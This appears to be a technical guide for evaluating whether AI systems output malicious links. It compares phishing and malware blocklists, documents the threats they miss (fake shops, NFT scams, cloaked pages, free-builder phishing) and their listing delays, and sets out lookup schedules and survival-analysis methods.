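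Lookups and browsers also handle redirects differently. If an AI system gives a link that forwards the user to a phishing page, a lookup checks only the first address, while the browser also checks the destination. Lee and colleagues found 1,994 groups of links that relied heavily on redirection. Safe Browsing had entries for 189 of the groups, and for 29 of those the entries included the destination.

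A researcher who downloads the hashed list also has to check shortened forms of each URL, as the browser does, because the hash of a full URL will not match the hash of its domain. Lee and colleagues describe collecting Google's hashes but do not mention shortened forms. If they compared only complete URLs, their 18.41% figure is too low.

The lookup sometimes flags a link that the browser lets through. The browser's copy of the list may be out of date, or the user may have turned protection off. Chrome has a standard and an enhanced level of protection, so two people with the same version can see different results. Automated tests often use a newly created browser profile, which may not have finished downloading the list.

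A lookup is better for checking whether a model gives out known malicious addresses, because it is fast and easy to repeat. To find out whether a user would have seen a warning, the evaluator has to open the link in a real browser, as *ReDence* did with Chrome, and record the browser's version and protection level. Doing both on a sample of links would show how often the results differ.

### Choosing feeds for a given test

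The choice of feeds depends most on the type of threat. Safe Browsing and OpenPhish are reasonable starting points for fake login pages. To judge a coding assistant that recommends downloads, the evaluator also needs a malware feed such as URLhaus. For some scams, no feed may be good enough. PhishFort, a commercial list, had none of the 135 job-scam sites in *Anansi*, and VirusTotal's many vendors together flagged only 29.6% of them. For such scams, the evaluator should plan for more human review from the start.

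Large totals make regional gaps easy to overlook. Rakuten was the only Japanese company among the ten most imitated brands in Lee and colleagues' data, with 604 of the 286,237 URLs. Someone testing a chatbot for Japanese users would learn little from a feed's coverage of that collection. A quick check is to count how many of a feed's recent entries imitate banks, shops and delivery companies in the users' country.

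Feeds that copy from one another add less coverage than they seem to. *MANTIS* (2025), which describes a system for detecting malicious domains, reports that VirusTotal passes on verdicts from Safe Browsing and PhishTank. A list's project page sometimes gives its sources, as malware-filter's does. When it doesn't, overlap with other lists can hint at a shared source. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compares three open lists of domains. Two of them shared 55,451 domains, while the third had only about 2,000 in common with either. The first two may share a source, although two large lists compiled independently could also overlap that much.

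Licences limit which feeds an evaluator can use and what they can publish. An AI company testing its own product would probably need Google's Web Risk, because the free Safe Browsing interface is for non-commercial use. Commercial vendors often forbid customers to share the data, even with researchers. Bouwman and colleagues got access only because one of them was an intern at a company that subscribed. A test that others are meant to repeat should include at least one feed they can get.

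Evaluators will also need the feed as it was on the relevant day. The protective DNS study chose two of its three lists partly because they keep archives. Some feeds, such as PhishTank, drop pages that go offline, so evaluators have to save their own copies. Kührer and colleagues downloaded most of their lists every three hours, and Li and colleagues collected theirs every hour. Some feeds list new entries without indicating when old ones expire, so the user has to decide. Li and colleagues treated such entries as valid for 30 days, whereas Bouwman and colleagues used 360 days to make overlap between feeds as likely as possible. This choice changes the number of flagged links, so it belongs in the write-up.

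These criteria usually leave several candidates, and a small trial can decide between them. The evaluator takes a sample of links from the AI system's output, checks by hand which ones are harmful, and looks them all up in every candidate feed. The evaluator first selects the feed that catches the most harmful links, then the one that catches the most of those the first feed missed. Without the hand check, a feed that flags everything could rank first. The case-control study ranked its sources in much the same way.

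## Kinds of threat that feeds miss most

Adding a second feed helps little if it misses the same kinds of threat as the first. The *ReDence* data from October 2026 suggest that this is common. Of the scam sites in that study, 934 tried to steal passwords or other credentials, and 61.2% of these were blocked by at least one of four protection systems at the first check. The other 3,108 sites took people's money in other ways, and only 17.4% of them were blocked by any of the four. Google Safe Browsing alone blocked 44.1% of the first group and 7.9% of the second. All the sites were new, so age is unlikely to explain the gap.

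### Fake shops and other scams without a login form

The table shows the share of sites that Chrome blocked at the first check and within seven days, for nine of the 17 scam categories in *ReDence*. The researchers reported every site to Google at the start, which probably raised the seven-day figures.

| Kind of scam | Sites | Blocked at first check | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
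| Bank or card company impersonation | 374 | 44.1% | 69.8% |
| Tech support | 161 | 34.2% | 58.4% |
| Government impersonation | 152 | 27.6% | 44.7% |
| Investment | 473 | 13.3% | 29.0% |
| Online purchase (fake shops) | 793 | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Counterfeit goods | 244 | 11.5% | 29.1% |
| Employment | 367 | 10.9% | 25.1% |
| Rental | 93 | 5.4% | 21.5% |
| Home improvement | 83 | 4.8% | 12.0% |

Even Chrome's 12.5% block rate for fake shops is probably inflated, because 113 of the 793 shops also tried to steal credentials. If Chrome blocked those 113 at its usual rate for credential theft, it blocked only about 7% of the other 680.

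Fake shops are harder to recognise than phishing pages, because phishing pages copy a known brand and ask for a password. A fake shop can have its own name, its own products and a working basket. The proof of fraud is often in other details, such as a company number that doesn't exist or a phone number that appears on several unrelated shops.

People also struggle to judge these sites. Two experienced reviewers spent up to two minutes on each of 60 scam sites from 12 categories, and they agreed on the right answer for only 37. They judged ten to be harmless and couldn't decide about the other 13. In interviews, they said that VirusTotal and online scam checkers had helped little because the results were often inconclusive or benign.

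Feed maintainers also have to avoid listing honest businesses by mistake. A genuine new shop may have a recent domain, few products and no reviews, just like a fake one. An early version of the *ReDence* detector wrongly flagged 34 of 1,200 legitimate sites, partly for reasons like these. That is under 3%, but a feed with the same error rate across the whole web would block many small businesses.

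*Scam Pandemic* (Bitaab, Cho and colleagues, 2021) had already concluded that defences were less mature against other scams than against phishing. It found 467,323 domains with names related to COVID-19 that people had registered between January and April 2020, of which only 1,047 (0.22%) were on phishing blocklists. That percentage doesn't measure the blocklists' coverage, because nobody checked how many of the domains were harmful, and many may never have had a website. The study did, however, find fake shops selling protective equipment. The 2026 figures support its conclusion with sites that reviewers had confirmed as scams.

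These gaps matter for any test of a shopping agent, an AI system that finds products and may buy them for the user. At the rates in the table, if one system sent users to 100 fake bank pages and another sent them to 100 fake shops, Safe Browsing would flag about 44 of the bank pages and 12 or 13 of the shops.

### Cryptocurrency and NFT scams

An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a blockchain record that represents a digital item such as an image. In *Unveiling the Risks of NFT Promotion Scams*, Saha Roy, Das and colleagues (2023) followed 439 phishing pages that imitated NFT projects. They found 57 by hand in 2022. They found the other 382 with a classifier in early 2023 and confirmed them by hand. They scanned every page with VirusTotal for a week after it first appeared on Twitter.

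At the end of that week, 324 of the pages (74%) had no detections from any of 76 security tools, and another 38 had just one. Ordinary phishing pages had a median of six. The four main blocklists showed the same pattern:

| List | NFT phishing | Ordinary phishing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google Safe Browsing | 23.3% | 84.1% |
| APWG exchange | 12.4% | 51.3% |
| OpenPhish | 8.3% | 37.2% |
| PhishTank | 7.2% | 22.4% |

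The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the NFT pages came from Twitter and the ordinary ones came from a public log of new website certificates. Anti-phishing systems watch that log for new sites, so the ordinary pages may have been easier to find. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

On the NFT pages, the victim connects a cryptocurrency wallet and approves a request that gives the thief control of its contents. None of the pages had a form for a password or card number. Many anti-phishing tools also compare new pages with a list of brands that criminals often imitate, but new NFT projects appear too quickly for such a list to stay current. Cheap domain endings, which can be a warning sign elsewhere, are common among legitimate NFT projects run by hobbyists.

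The four blocklists did even worse on rug pulls, which are projects that sell tokens and then disappear with the money, listing none of the 31 that the researchers tracked. A rug pull looks almost identical to an honest project until the sale is over, so a scanner has very little to detect before then. As with phantom domains, whether this counts as a miss depends on whether the evaluator is measuring present or future harm.

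These figures are more than three years old, and newer work supports them only indirectly. *ReDence* has no separate category for cryptocurrency, and its closest category, investment scams, had 13.3% coverage at the first check. The three studies that show the widest gaps are also not fully independent, because Sayak Saha Roy worked on *ReDence*, the NFT study and the study of free website builders described next.

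A coding assistant may produce threats that are even harder to list. An address meant for programs, like the one in the trader's script, may have no web page that a scanner could recognise as a scam.

### Phishing on free website builders

Services such as Weebly, Wix and Google Sites let anyone put up a website without paying or writing code, usually at an address under the service's own domain. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) measures how well the main lists cover phishing on these sites. A later version of the paper, with data from November 2022 to May 2023, compares 31,405 phishing URLs on 17 free services with the same number on domains that the criminals had set up themselves. Both groups came from Twitter and Facebook posts, in the same proportions.

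| List | Free website builders | Self-hosted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google Safe Browsing | 18.4% | 74.2% |
| APWG exchange | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| OpenPhish | 11.7% | 30.5% |
| PhishTank | 4.1% | 17.4% |

Google's 18.4% is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same paper. In the breakdown by service, Safe Browsing listed 60% of the 7,031 Weebly URLs and 68% of the 5,934 on 000webhost. Those two services alone would bring its coverage of the whole collection to 26%, and adding up all 17 gives 45%. According to the paper's text, Google had also listed about 31% of the free-hosted URLs and 83% of the self-hosted ones within 24 hours. Every version of the figures has Google listing a much smaller share of free-hosted pages than self-hosted ones, but the 18.4% is best read as the low end of a range.

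Several signals that help scanners find phishing don't work on pages hosted by free website builders. A young domain is normally suspicious, but these pages inherit the age of the builder's domain. Their median domain age was 13.7 years, while self-hosted phishing pages in a comparison sample had a median of 71 days. Pages on free builders also share the builder's security certificate, so they never appear as new sites in the certificate log. Search engines are little help, since Google had indexed only 4.1% of the free-hosted phishing URLs in an earlier collection. And because the builders supply templates, a phishing page can have much the same code as a legitimate one.

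Listing the whole domain would catch all these pages at once, but it would also block far more innocent sites. If a service hosts a million websites and 1,000 of them are phishing pages, blocking its domain would stop all 1,000 but also cut off the other 999,000 sites. The maintainer therefore has to find and list each page separately, while the criminal can make another one for free.

Shared internet addresses cause a similar problem. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) cites a finding that IP addresses stay on blocklists for 20 to 30 days on average. During that time, a cloud company may give the address to a new customer, who inherits the listing.

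Coverage also varied a lot between services. Google listed only 25% of the phishing URLs on its own Google Sites and 11% of those on WordPress. Removal rates varied just as much. Weebly took down 59% of the reported pages, Google Sites 8% and WordPress 5%. Saha Roy and colleagues found that the services with low removal rates often ignored their reports or didn't follow up on them.

The fake Wells Fargo page that Perplexity recommended was on Google Sites, so AI search engines do sometimes send people to fake pages on website builders. *ReDence* can't show whether feeds' coverage of these pages has improved since 2023, because it finds new sites through the certificate log, where pages that share a builder's certificate don't appear.

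### Cloaked pages

Cloaking hides a page's harmful content from scanners. *PhishFarm* is the best-known study of its effect. With PayPal's permission, the researchers made 2,380 harmless imitations of PayPal pages, each on a new domain. They reported groups of these pages to ten anti-phishing organisations over two rounds of tests and watched for warnings in the major desktop and mobile browsers.

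The first round took place in mid-2017 and helped the team design the full test in July 2018. The full test had 1,980 sites, with 396 for each of five organisations. One in six sites was open to every visitor, and the others used one of five kinds of cloaking modelled on real phishing sites. Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by one of the researchers, gives the overall results:

| | Open pages | Cloaked pages |
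|---|---:|---:|
| Crawlers reached the phishing content | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| At least one browser blocked the page | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Average time until blocking | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

Cloaking cut coverage by 53% on these figures, though the paper says "over 55%". Much of the loss occurred because crawlers never reached the phishing content. If the lists had blocked the cloaked pages they did reach at the same rate as open pages, coverage would have been about 31%. The cloaked pages also received about half as many visits, which may partly explain the remaining shortfall.

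The effect also depended on who the page was meant for. No browser blocked the pages that only phone users could see, and some organisations missed every page restricted to visitors from certain countries. Phone users had even less protection than these results suggest, because blocklist warnings weren't working properly in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox.

The researchers told Google, Microsoft, the browser makers and the APWG what they had found. Detection then improved for several kinds of cloaking, including the kind aimed at phones, and blocking became more consistent between phones and desktop computers. The 2018 figures therefore don't describe today's browsers, but newer tests suggest that the underlying problem remains. Doupé describes a later experiment with another kind of cloaking, in which Chrome and Opera blocked none of the 150 test pages and Edge blocked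 21. Detection of the cloaked pages in Pourmohamad and colleagues' 2023 test was little better.

Regular testing would show whether defences are keeping up. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes using the original test system to regularly measure how quickly browser blocklists respond.

Cloaking appears to be common, though estimates vary. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 ready-made phishing kits from 2020 to 2023 and found no evasion in 284, which leaves 78% with at least some. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an earlier study that found cloaking in 2,831 of 2,933 kits, or 97%. Both figures count kits, and one kit can produce thousands of pages or none, so neither gives the share of live phishing pages that use cloaking.

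Better image recognition doesn't solve the problem, because the software still needs access to the page's content. *PhishLumos* (2025) tested two appearance-based detectors on phishing sites whose content the scanner couldn't reach. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.023 and 0.000. Reports from people seem to help more. In the *PhishLang* experiments, the researchers' reports improved detection most for evasive pages.

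An AI system that opens a page from a data centre before recommending it may also get the harmless version and tell the user that the site looks fine.

### Text-message scams

Feeds depend on people sending them links, and few links from text messages seem to reach them. Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025), in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, note that researchers can get phishing links from OpenPhish, PhishTank and the APWG but have no comparable public source for text messages. They worked instead with a large mobile operator, whose UK customers sent in 1.35 million reports between March and July 2024, mostly of texts that had got past the operator's filters. About 40% of the distinct messages were scams, and 35% were ordinary spam.

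This collection can't show how many malicious links feeds miss, because the researchers used feeds to label the links. They counted a link as malicious if at least one vendor on VirusTotal flagged it. If no vendor did, they put the message in an "unknown" group, which would include any scams that every vendor missed.

In a more direct test of the tools, Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam conversations that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They report that antivirus tools misclassified many of the links. But the text was extracted from screenshots by software that a manual check found to be only a little over 85% accurate. One misread character turns a known scam link into an address that no feed lists, so transcription errors may explain some of the misses.

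Many of the links also went through URL shorteners, which redirect to the real destination, so an evaluator needs to look up both addresses.

About half the conversations depended on getting the victim to reply, often with a fake job offer or a message that seemed to have gone to the wrong number. These scams may not need a link, so a feed of links has nothing to match. They were also growing by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams that rely on a click, although some of that growth may reflect more people posting on Reddit.

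Asking a language model to judge the message text doesn't yet make up for what the feeds miss. Lu and Butler found false-positive rates as high as 60.2% and false-negative rates as high as 18.8% among the models they tested. The 15.6% for job-scam sites in *Anansi* is probably still the closest thing to a coverage figure for links sent by message.

### Other languages and small campaigns

Feeds probably miss more phishing in languages other than English, but there is little direct evidence. Criminals work in many languages, and the kits that Ousat and colleagues collected covered 23 of them. Human reviewers can miss these sites too. In the study of free website builders, one of the two reviewers failed to recognise eight phishing sites that were mainly in Spanish or Chinese.

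*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports related measurements for email. The researchers translated 170 legitimate emails and nine phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi and asked three language models to classify them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of the legitimate emails in English and an average of 24.1% in the other languages. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 10.0% to 13.7%, and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%.

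These errors are false alarms, the opposite of a feed's misses. In Bangla, Claude's precision fell to 14.8%, which fits only if it caught all nine phishing emails and also flagged 52 legitimate ones. This shows the risk of using a language model to label foreign-language pages without checking for false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many such pages the feeds contain.

The visitor's country matters separately from the page's language, and the evidence for its effect is better. *PhishFarm* found that lists missed English-language pages that only visitors from certain places could see. An evaluator testing a chatbot for users in Brazil, for example, would need to open links from a Brazilian connection.

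The evidence that feeds miss a threat is weakest for small targeted campaigns. A page that imitates one company's internal login may go to only a few dozen employees, so few people can report it. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* points out that Spamhaus, one of the major blocklist providers, concentrates on spam, a different threat from the more deceptive emails sent to companies, but it gives no coverage figure. A public chatbot would rarely produce a link to one of these pages on its own, but an assistant that reads an employee's email could easily repeat one.

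### Where these threats could appear in AI output

The studies of feeds did not test AI systems, so the last column below is a judgement about where each kind of threat would most likely turn up.

| Kind of threat | Evidence of under-listing | Date of the data | Likely AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shops | Safe Browsing blocked 12.5% at first check, against 44.1% of bank impersonations | October 2026 | Shopping agents; search answers about products |
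| Investment, job and rental scams | Safe Browsing blocked 13.3%, 10.9% and 5.4% at first check | October 2026 | Search answers about money, work or housing |
| Cryptocurrency and NFT scams | 74% of NFT phishing pages had no detections after a week | 2022–23; only indirect support since | Code that handles wallets or payments; search answers |
| Phishing on free website builders | Safe Browsing listed 18–45%, against 74–83% of self-hosted pages | 2022–23; no update from *ReDence* | Search answers about logins or customer support; code that loads files from shared hosts |
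| Cloaked pages | Browsers blocked 23.0%, against 49.4% of open pages | 2018; a 2023 test also found poor coverage | Search answers; agents that open links |
| Text-message scams | Antivirus tools misclassified many links; some scams have no link | 2020–25 | Assistants that read or summarise messages |
| Phishing in other languages | No direct coverage figure | Related email test from 2025 | Search answers and shopping agents outside English |
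| Small targeted campaigns | No coverage figure; few people can report them | Comment from 2024 | Assistants with access to company email |

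## Choosing when to look a link up

An evaluator who looks up a shopping agent's links immediately could report half the harm rate of one who waits a week, since Chrome's coverage of the fake shops in *ReDence* more than doubled in that time. Published delays range from under an hour to more than nine months, largely because researchers measured them from different events, so they are hard to use for choosing when to look a link up.

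### The events to keep apart

| Event | How to date it |
|---|---|
| Site goes online | Hard to observe; the domain's registration date is only an earliest limit |
| First victim | Usually only the host or the imitated company has the visit records |
| First report | Known to whoever sent or received it |
| Listing | Repeated lookups, or the feed's own timestamp |
| Takedown | Repeated visits to the page |
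| Delisting | Repeated lookups after the listing |
| AI output | The evaluator's log |
| Lookup | The evaluator's log |

The first six usually happen in roughly this order, though some never happen at all. The AI output can fall anywhere among them.

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dated most of these events for attacks that imitated one large financial company. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's servers, and those requests leave a record of each visit. They matched a year of these records, ending in September 2019, with 404,628 phishing URLs. They measured time from detection, which they defined as when a page appeared in the APWG's exchange or the company's own feed.

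| Event | Average time from detection |
|---|---:|
| First visit by a non-victim, probably the attacker testing the page | 9 h 42 min before |
| First victim | 8 h 44 min before |
| Browser warnings reach full effect | about 7 h after |
| Last victim | 12 h 26 min after |

Just over 62% of the victims visited before detection. Warnings then took time to work. Among people whose browsers had built-in protection, the attacks were still 72% as effective after one hour as they had been before detection, and 44% after two. From about the seventh hour, the figure stayed below 10%.

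These averages describe a typical attack better than a typical victim. The largest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and the busiest campaign ran for 259 days. The team counted only visits within a week of a listing, which makes long campaigns look shorter than they were. Its method covered only sites that loaded the company's files, about 39% of the known sites imitating the company.

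### How the starting point changes the delay

Suppose criminals register a domain on 1 March and put a fake bank page on it at 8:00 on 10 April. The first victim arrives at 9:00, someone reports the page at 17:00, and Google lists it at 18:00. Google has listed the page one hour after the report, nine hours after the first victim arrived, ten hours after the page went online and 40 days after registration. If a chatbot recommended the page at noon, the delay that matters for an AI evaluation is the six hours between the recommendation and the listing.

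*PhishTime* measures delay from the time a page is reported. In six rounds beginning in May 2019, the researchers set up 2,862 fake PayPal pages, reported them, and checked desktop browsers at least every ten minutes for a week. Safe Browsing listed 92.9% of the pages without evasion techniques, and its median delay averaged 56 minutes across the six rounds. SmartScreen listed 93.2% and took just under three hours. When the reported link led to the page through the link shortener bit.ly, Safe Browsing also took almost three hours to list the page itself, and its coverage fell to 86.1%.

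All this is close to a best case because the researchers sent the addresses directly to Google through an interface that was not yet public. An evaluator can't assume that anyone has reported the links in an AI system's output.

Lee and colleagues start timing later in a page's life, when it enters the APWG's exchange, but measure a longer delay. Safe Browsing's median delay was 5.8 hours and its mean was 108.7 hours, or 4.5 days. In this study, the researchers did not report every page to Google.

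*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest delays. Across 690,502 phishing domains, the median time from registration to detection was 42.4 days and the mean was 286.2. The median was 16.3 days for domains that criminals had registered themselves and 86 days for hacked domains. For hacked domains, the count starts when the honest owner registered the name, perhaps years before the attack. Criminals can also leave a new domain unused for weeks, so neither median measures how long a live phishing page went unnoticed.

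The same study's comparison between lists needs even more care, because the team had APWG data from 15 July 2021 but data from the other lists only from 31 May 2024. The study puts OpenPhish an average of 257.9 days behind the APWG, and Phishunt 676.1 days behind. If the APWG and another list had both added a domain on 15 July 2021, and the team dated the other list's entry by when they first downloaded that list, the gap would appear to be 1,051 days. A domain can also appear on two lists because of two separate attacks. OpenPhish's median gap of 4.1 days is more believable, though the different start dates could distort that too.

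*Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro, 2019) comes closest to measuring the delay that matters for an AI evaluation, because it starts timing when a link appears on Twitter. The study collected about 183 million tweets with links in October and November 2017 and measured the time between each link's first tweet and its entry into Safe Browsing. In October, seven domains supplied 76% of the 3,273 links that Google classed as social engineering, a category that includes phishing. Most of the links on those domains took 18 to 26 days to be listed. With the seven domains removed, most links were listed within six hours, and some were listed before anyone in the sample tweeted them.

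These delays cannot exceed a month, because Bell and colleagues counted only links that Google listed within a month of the first tweet. They also criticise an earlier Twitter study for treating every repeat of a link as a new event, which shortens the average delay because late repeats fall closer to the listing date. When a chatbot gives one scam link to many people over several weeks, the delay can likewise be measured from the first output or from each one. The first measure shows how long the link circulated without a warning, and the second shows how long each user had the link before a warning existed.

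| Source | Clock starts | Delay until listing |
|---|---|---|
| *PhishTime* | Report to Google and others | 56 minutes for plain pages |
| Lee and colleagues | Entry in the APWG's exchange | Median 5.8 hours; mean 4.5 days |
| Oest and colleagues | First victim | Mean 8 h 44 min |
| Bell and colleagues | First tweet | Often under 6 hours; 18–26 days for a few large domains |
| Lim and colleagues | Domain registration | Median 42.4 days; mean 286.2 days |

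The first, second and fourth rows concern Safe Browsing. The other two mainly concern the APWG's exchange.

### Pages that never reach the list

An average delay covers only the pages that a feed eventually listed, so it can make a poor system look fast. In the last round of *PhishTime*, the researchers reported 54 cloaked pages through Google's ordinary web form and another 54 through a browser extension that also sends evidence such as a screenshot. The median delay was 38 minutes for the form and 10 hours 13 minutes for the extension. But Google listed only 11 of the pages reported through the form, compared with 49 of those reported through the extension. Counting all 54 pages in each group, Google listed half of the extension group within a day but never listed half of the form group.

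The delays that Lee and colleagues report likewise cover only the 18.4% of pages that Safe Browsing listed. To measure lifetimes, the team visited each page every half hour and treated it as gone after three failed visits in a row. The median page lasted 5.46 hours after it entered the exchange, but the mean was 54 hours because a minority stayed up for weeks. Pages imitating the US Postal Service lasted a median of 1.76 hours, compared with 8.68 hours for those imitating Facebook.

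The paper's means are rough, because the subgroup means don't match the overall ones. Listed pages lasted 55.9 hours on average and unlisted ones 36.0, which combine to about 40 hours for the whole collection, but the paper gives 54. The average listing delays for direct and redirecting links combine to about 92 hours, but the paper gives 108.7.

The paper's most striking claim is that 83.93% of phishing sites were already down before Safe Browsing detected them. It words this in three ways, each with a different meaning:

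- In the abstract, the figure is a share of all phishing sites. That can't be literally right, because Google never listed 81.6% of them.
- Elsewhere it is the share of Google's detections that came after the site had gone. On that reading, Google listed about 8,500 pages while they were still up, or 3% of the whole collection.
- In the detailed results, it is the share of takedowns that came sooner than Google's *average* delay of 108.7 hours.

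The last version fits the paper's other numbers best. If 83.93% of sites were gone by then, 16.07% were still up, which is close to the 16.44% of listed sites that the paper separately reports lasted more than 4.5 days. But comparing pages with the average is a poor way to tell whether each one was down before its own listing. Suppose Google lists nine pages after 5 hours and a tenth after 1,000 hours, and the first nine each stay up for 8 hours. The average delay is 104.5 hours, so 90% of the pages were down before the "average detection", even though Google listed all nine while they were live.

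Google therefore probably listed between 3% and 18.4% of the collection in time to warn anyone. The true share seems to be above the bottom of that range, since listed pages stayed up for a median of 7.9 hours and Google took a median of 5.8 hours to list them.

### When entries disappear

A lookup can also come too late. After the final round of *PhishTime*, the researchers replaced their pages with error messages and kept watching the blocklists. The earliest removal came 29 days after the report. Entries can last much longer. When Bell and colleagues ended their experiment after 150 days, Safe Browsing still listed more than 1,000 of the tweeted links in each of two categories, social engineering and malware. Some of those sites may still have been dangerous, but the researchers also raise the possibility of false positives.

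PhishTank removes offline pages from its current file, so a page that stays up for only five or six hours may be listed there for less than a day. A lookup one month after the AI output could therefore still find the link in Safe Browsing but not in PhishTank's file.

A feed can keep an entry after the domain is gone. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains disappeared from the registry an average of 11.5 days after detection. If someone else then registers the name, the old entry may flag a harmless new site.

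### Links from live search and links from training

When an AI system searches the web, it can find a page that went online that morning. A lookup at the moment of output may miss a harmful link that a second lookup the next day might flag. Judging by the visits in Oest and colleagues, the risk to the user is probably greatest before the link is flagged. Search may reduce the problem a little, because a search engine has to find and index a page before it can return it. None of these timing studies measured AI answers, so it isn't known how many harmful search results are returned before they are flagged.

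A link memorised in training may be too old to appear in the current feed. If a model's training data end in January and an evaluator tests it in December, every address it has memorised is at least ten months old. By then the site may have gone offline and the feed may have dropped it, or the feed may never have listed it. Waiting another week is unlikely to help in either case. The evaluator needs archived copies of the feed from the months before the training data ended, with a record of when each entry appeared and disappeared. Whether an entry for a dead site counts as a hit depends on the study's definition of harm.

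The evaluator's log should record whether the system searched the web for each answer. If the log doesn't show this, the domain's registration date may help, as it did in the trader's case, although a domain registered before the training data ends could have come from either the training data or a search. Running the same prompts with search turned off gives a cleaner test of what the model has memorised.

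### Reporting a link changes the feed

The *PhishLang* researchers looked up each phishing page their detector found, reported it to the services that had missed it, and watched for up to a week. The results for 1,595 ordinary phishing pages were:

| List | Before reporting | After reporting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google Safe Browsing | 50.9% | 84.3% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 34.3% | 74.3% |
| OpenPhish | 22.6% | 47.1% |
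| PhishTank | 14.8% | 36.9% |

Reporting doesn't explain the whole rise, because some of the pages would have ended up on the lists anyway. The researchers reported every page a service had missed, so they had no similar group of unreported pages to show how much difference reporting made.

*PhishTime* gives better evidence that reports matter, because the researchers sent some pages to only one organisation. Safe Browsing eventually listed 98.1% of the pages they reported only to the APWG, compared with 16.2% of those they reported only to PayPal. Part of the difference came from a fault in PayPal's detection system during one round. The APWG result suggests that APWG reports were reaching Google in 2019, perhaps through other companies, even though Lee and colleagues say Google had no access to the APWG's data.

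An evaluator who reports a link on Monday and finds it listed on Tuesday may be measuring the effect of the report. Delaying every report until the study ends would give cleaner data but leave people exposed to scams the evaluator already knows about. It is better to do the first lookup, then report any link that a careful check confirms as dangerous, and analyse later lookups of that link separately.

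A lookup that sends the full address can also reveal the link to the feed. *PhishTime* checked URLs through a Safe Browsing interface that didn't reveal them, and turned off features in its test browsers that might have.

### A lookup schedule

Five lookups cover most of the delays in these studies, though no single lookup serves every purpose. Each is timed from the AI output, so a link from Friday waits as long before each lookup as a link from Monday.

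| Lookup | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| At output | Shows whether a warning was available to someone who clicked straight away |
| One hour | Catches fast listings, such as plain pages that someone has just reported |
| One day | Allows several times Safe Browsing's median delay of 5.8 hours in Lee and colleagues |
| One week | Catches slower listings and matches the follow-up in *PhishTime* and *PhishLang* |
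| One month | Catches late listings like the 18–26 days in Bell and colleagues |

Day 28 is a sensible choice for the last lookup because it comes just before the earliest removal in *PhishTime*. If a feed drops pages sooner, the evaluator can use saved copies of the feed to record whether the link has ever appeared since the model produced the output, and to check a time that wasn't on the original schedule.

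At each lookup, the evaluator should open the link safely and note whether the page is still up and what it contains. A listing three weeks later doesn't prove that the page was harmful when the AI system recommended it, because someone may have hacked the site in the meantime. Bell and colleagues describe a related problem that arises when Google lists a whole site after a new incident, which makes an old link on that site look like a late detection. Saving a copy of the page when the AI system outputs the link helps settle such cases.

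A lookup made when the model outputs the link shows whether a feed could have protected the user immediately. A lookup one week later is usually better for judging whether the link was dangerous, as long as the evaluator checks late listings against the saved pages. For memorised links, the one-hour lookup adds little and the archive search matters more.

### Links not yet listed when the study ends

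Most studies collect outputs over several days or weeks, so the newest links won't reach the one-month lookup before the study ends. Survival analysis, a set of methods for measuring the time until an event, can still use these links for as long as the evaluator followed them. They are called *censored* because the evaluator knows that the feed hadn't listed them by a certain time, but not whether it listed them later.

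In an invented example, a careful check has found 100 links to be harmful. The study ends after the one-day lookup for 24 of them and after the one-week lookup for another 10.

| Lookup | Followed and not yet listed | Newly listed | Estimated share still unlisted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At output | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| One hour | 90 | 9 | 81% |
| One day | 81 | 27 | 54% |
| One week | 30 | 5 | 45% |
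| One month | 15 | 3 | 36% |

At each lookup, the evaluator multiplies the previous share by the fraction of followed links that stayed unlisted. At one week, 25 of the 30 links were still unlisted, so the estimate is 54% × 25/30 = 45%. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of links still followed and unlisted just before lookup i, and dᵢ is the number newly listed.

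The feed lists an estimated 64% of the links within a month. Dividing the 54 listed links by all 100 gives 54%, which is too low because it treats the 34 unfinished links as if the feed would never list them. Dropping those 34 gives 54 out of 66, or 82%, which is too high because it removes only links that the feed had not listed.

The median delay is also longer when all the harmful links are counted. It falls between one day and one week, because 54% of them were still unlisted after a day, compared with between one hour and one day among the 54 listed links. The one-month estimate in the last row is based on only 15 links, so it is much less certain than the earlier ones.

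The method assumes that links that left the study would have been as likely to be listed as those that stayed. This is reasonable if they left only because the study ended and the mix of links hadn't changed. It is less safe for links that the evaluator reported, because the most obvious scams are the most likely to be reported and might soon have been listed anyway.

Takedowns need different treatment because listing a page after it has gone offline is too late to warn anyone. Suppose 50 of 100 pages go offline on the first day without being listed, and the feed lists 25 of the other 50 on the second day. Treating the first 50 as censored gives an estimate that the feed lists 50% of pages by the end of the second day, but it listed only 25% of them while they were up. An evaluator measuring protection should keep all 100 pages in the denominator and count the first 50 as having gone offline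 unlisted.

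## Combining verdicts from several vendors

A VirusTotal report can contain more than 90 vendors' verdicts on one link, and the evaluator has to turn them into one label. The most lenient rule counts the link as malicious if any vendor flags it. A stricter rule requires flags from at least k vendors, and a third counts only the verdicts of a short list of trusted vendors. Zhang and colleagues found 4,414 domains flagged by at least one vendor but only 273 flagged by three or more, so the choice of rule can change a harm rate about sixteenfold.

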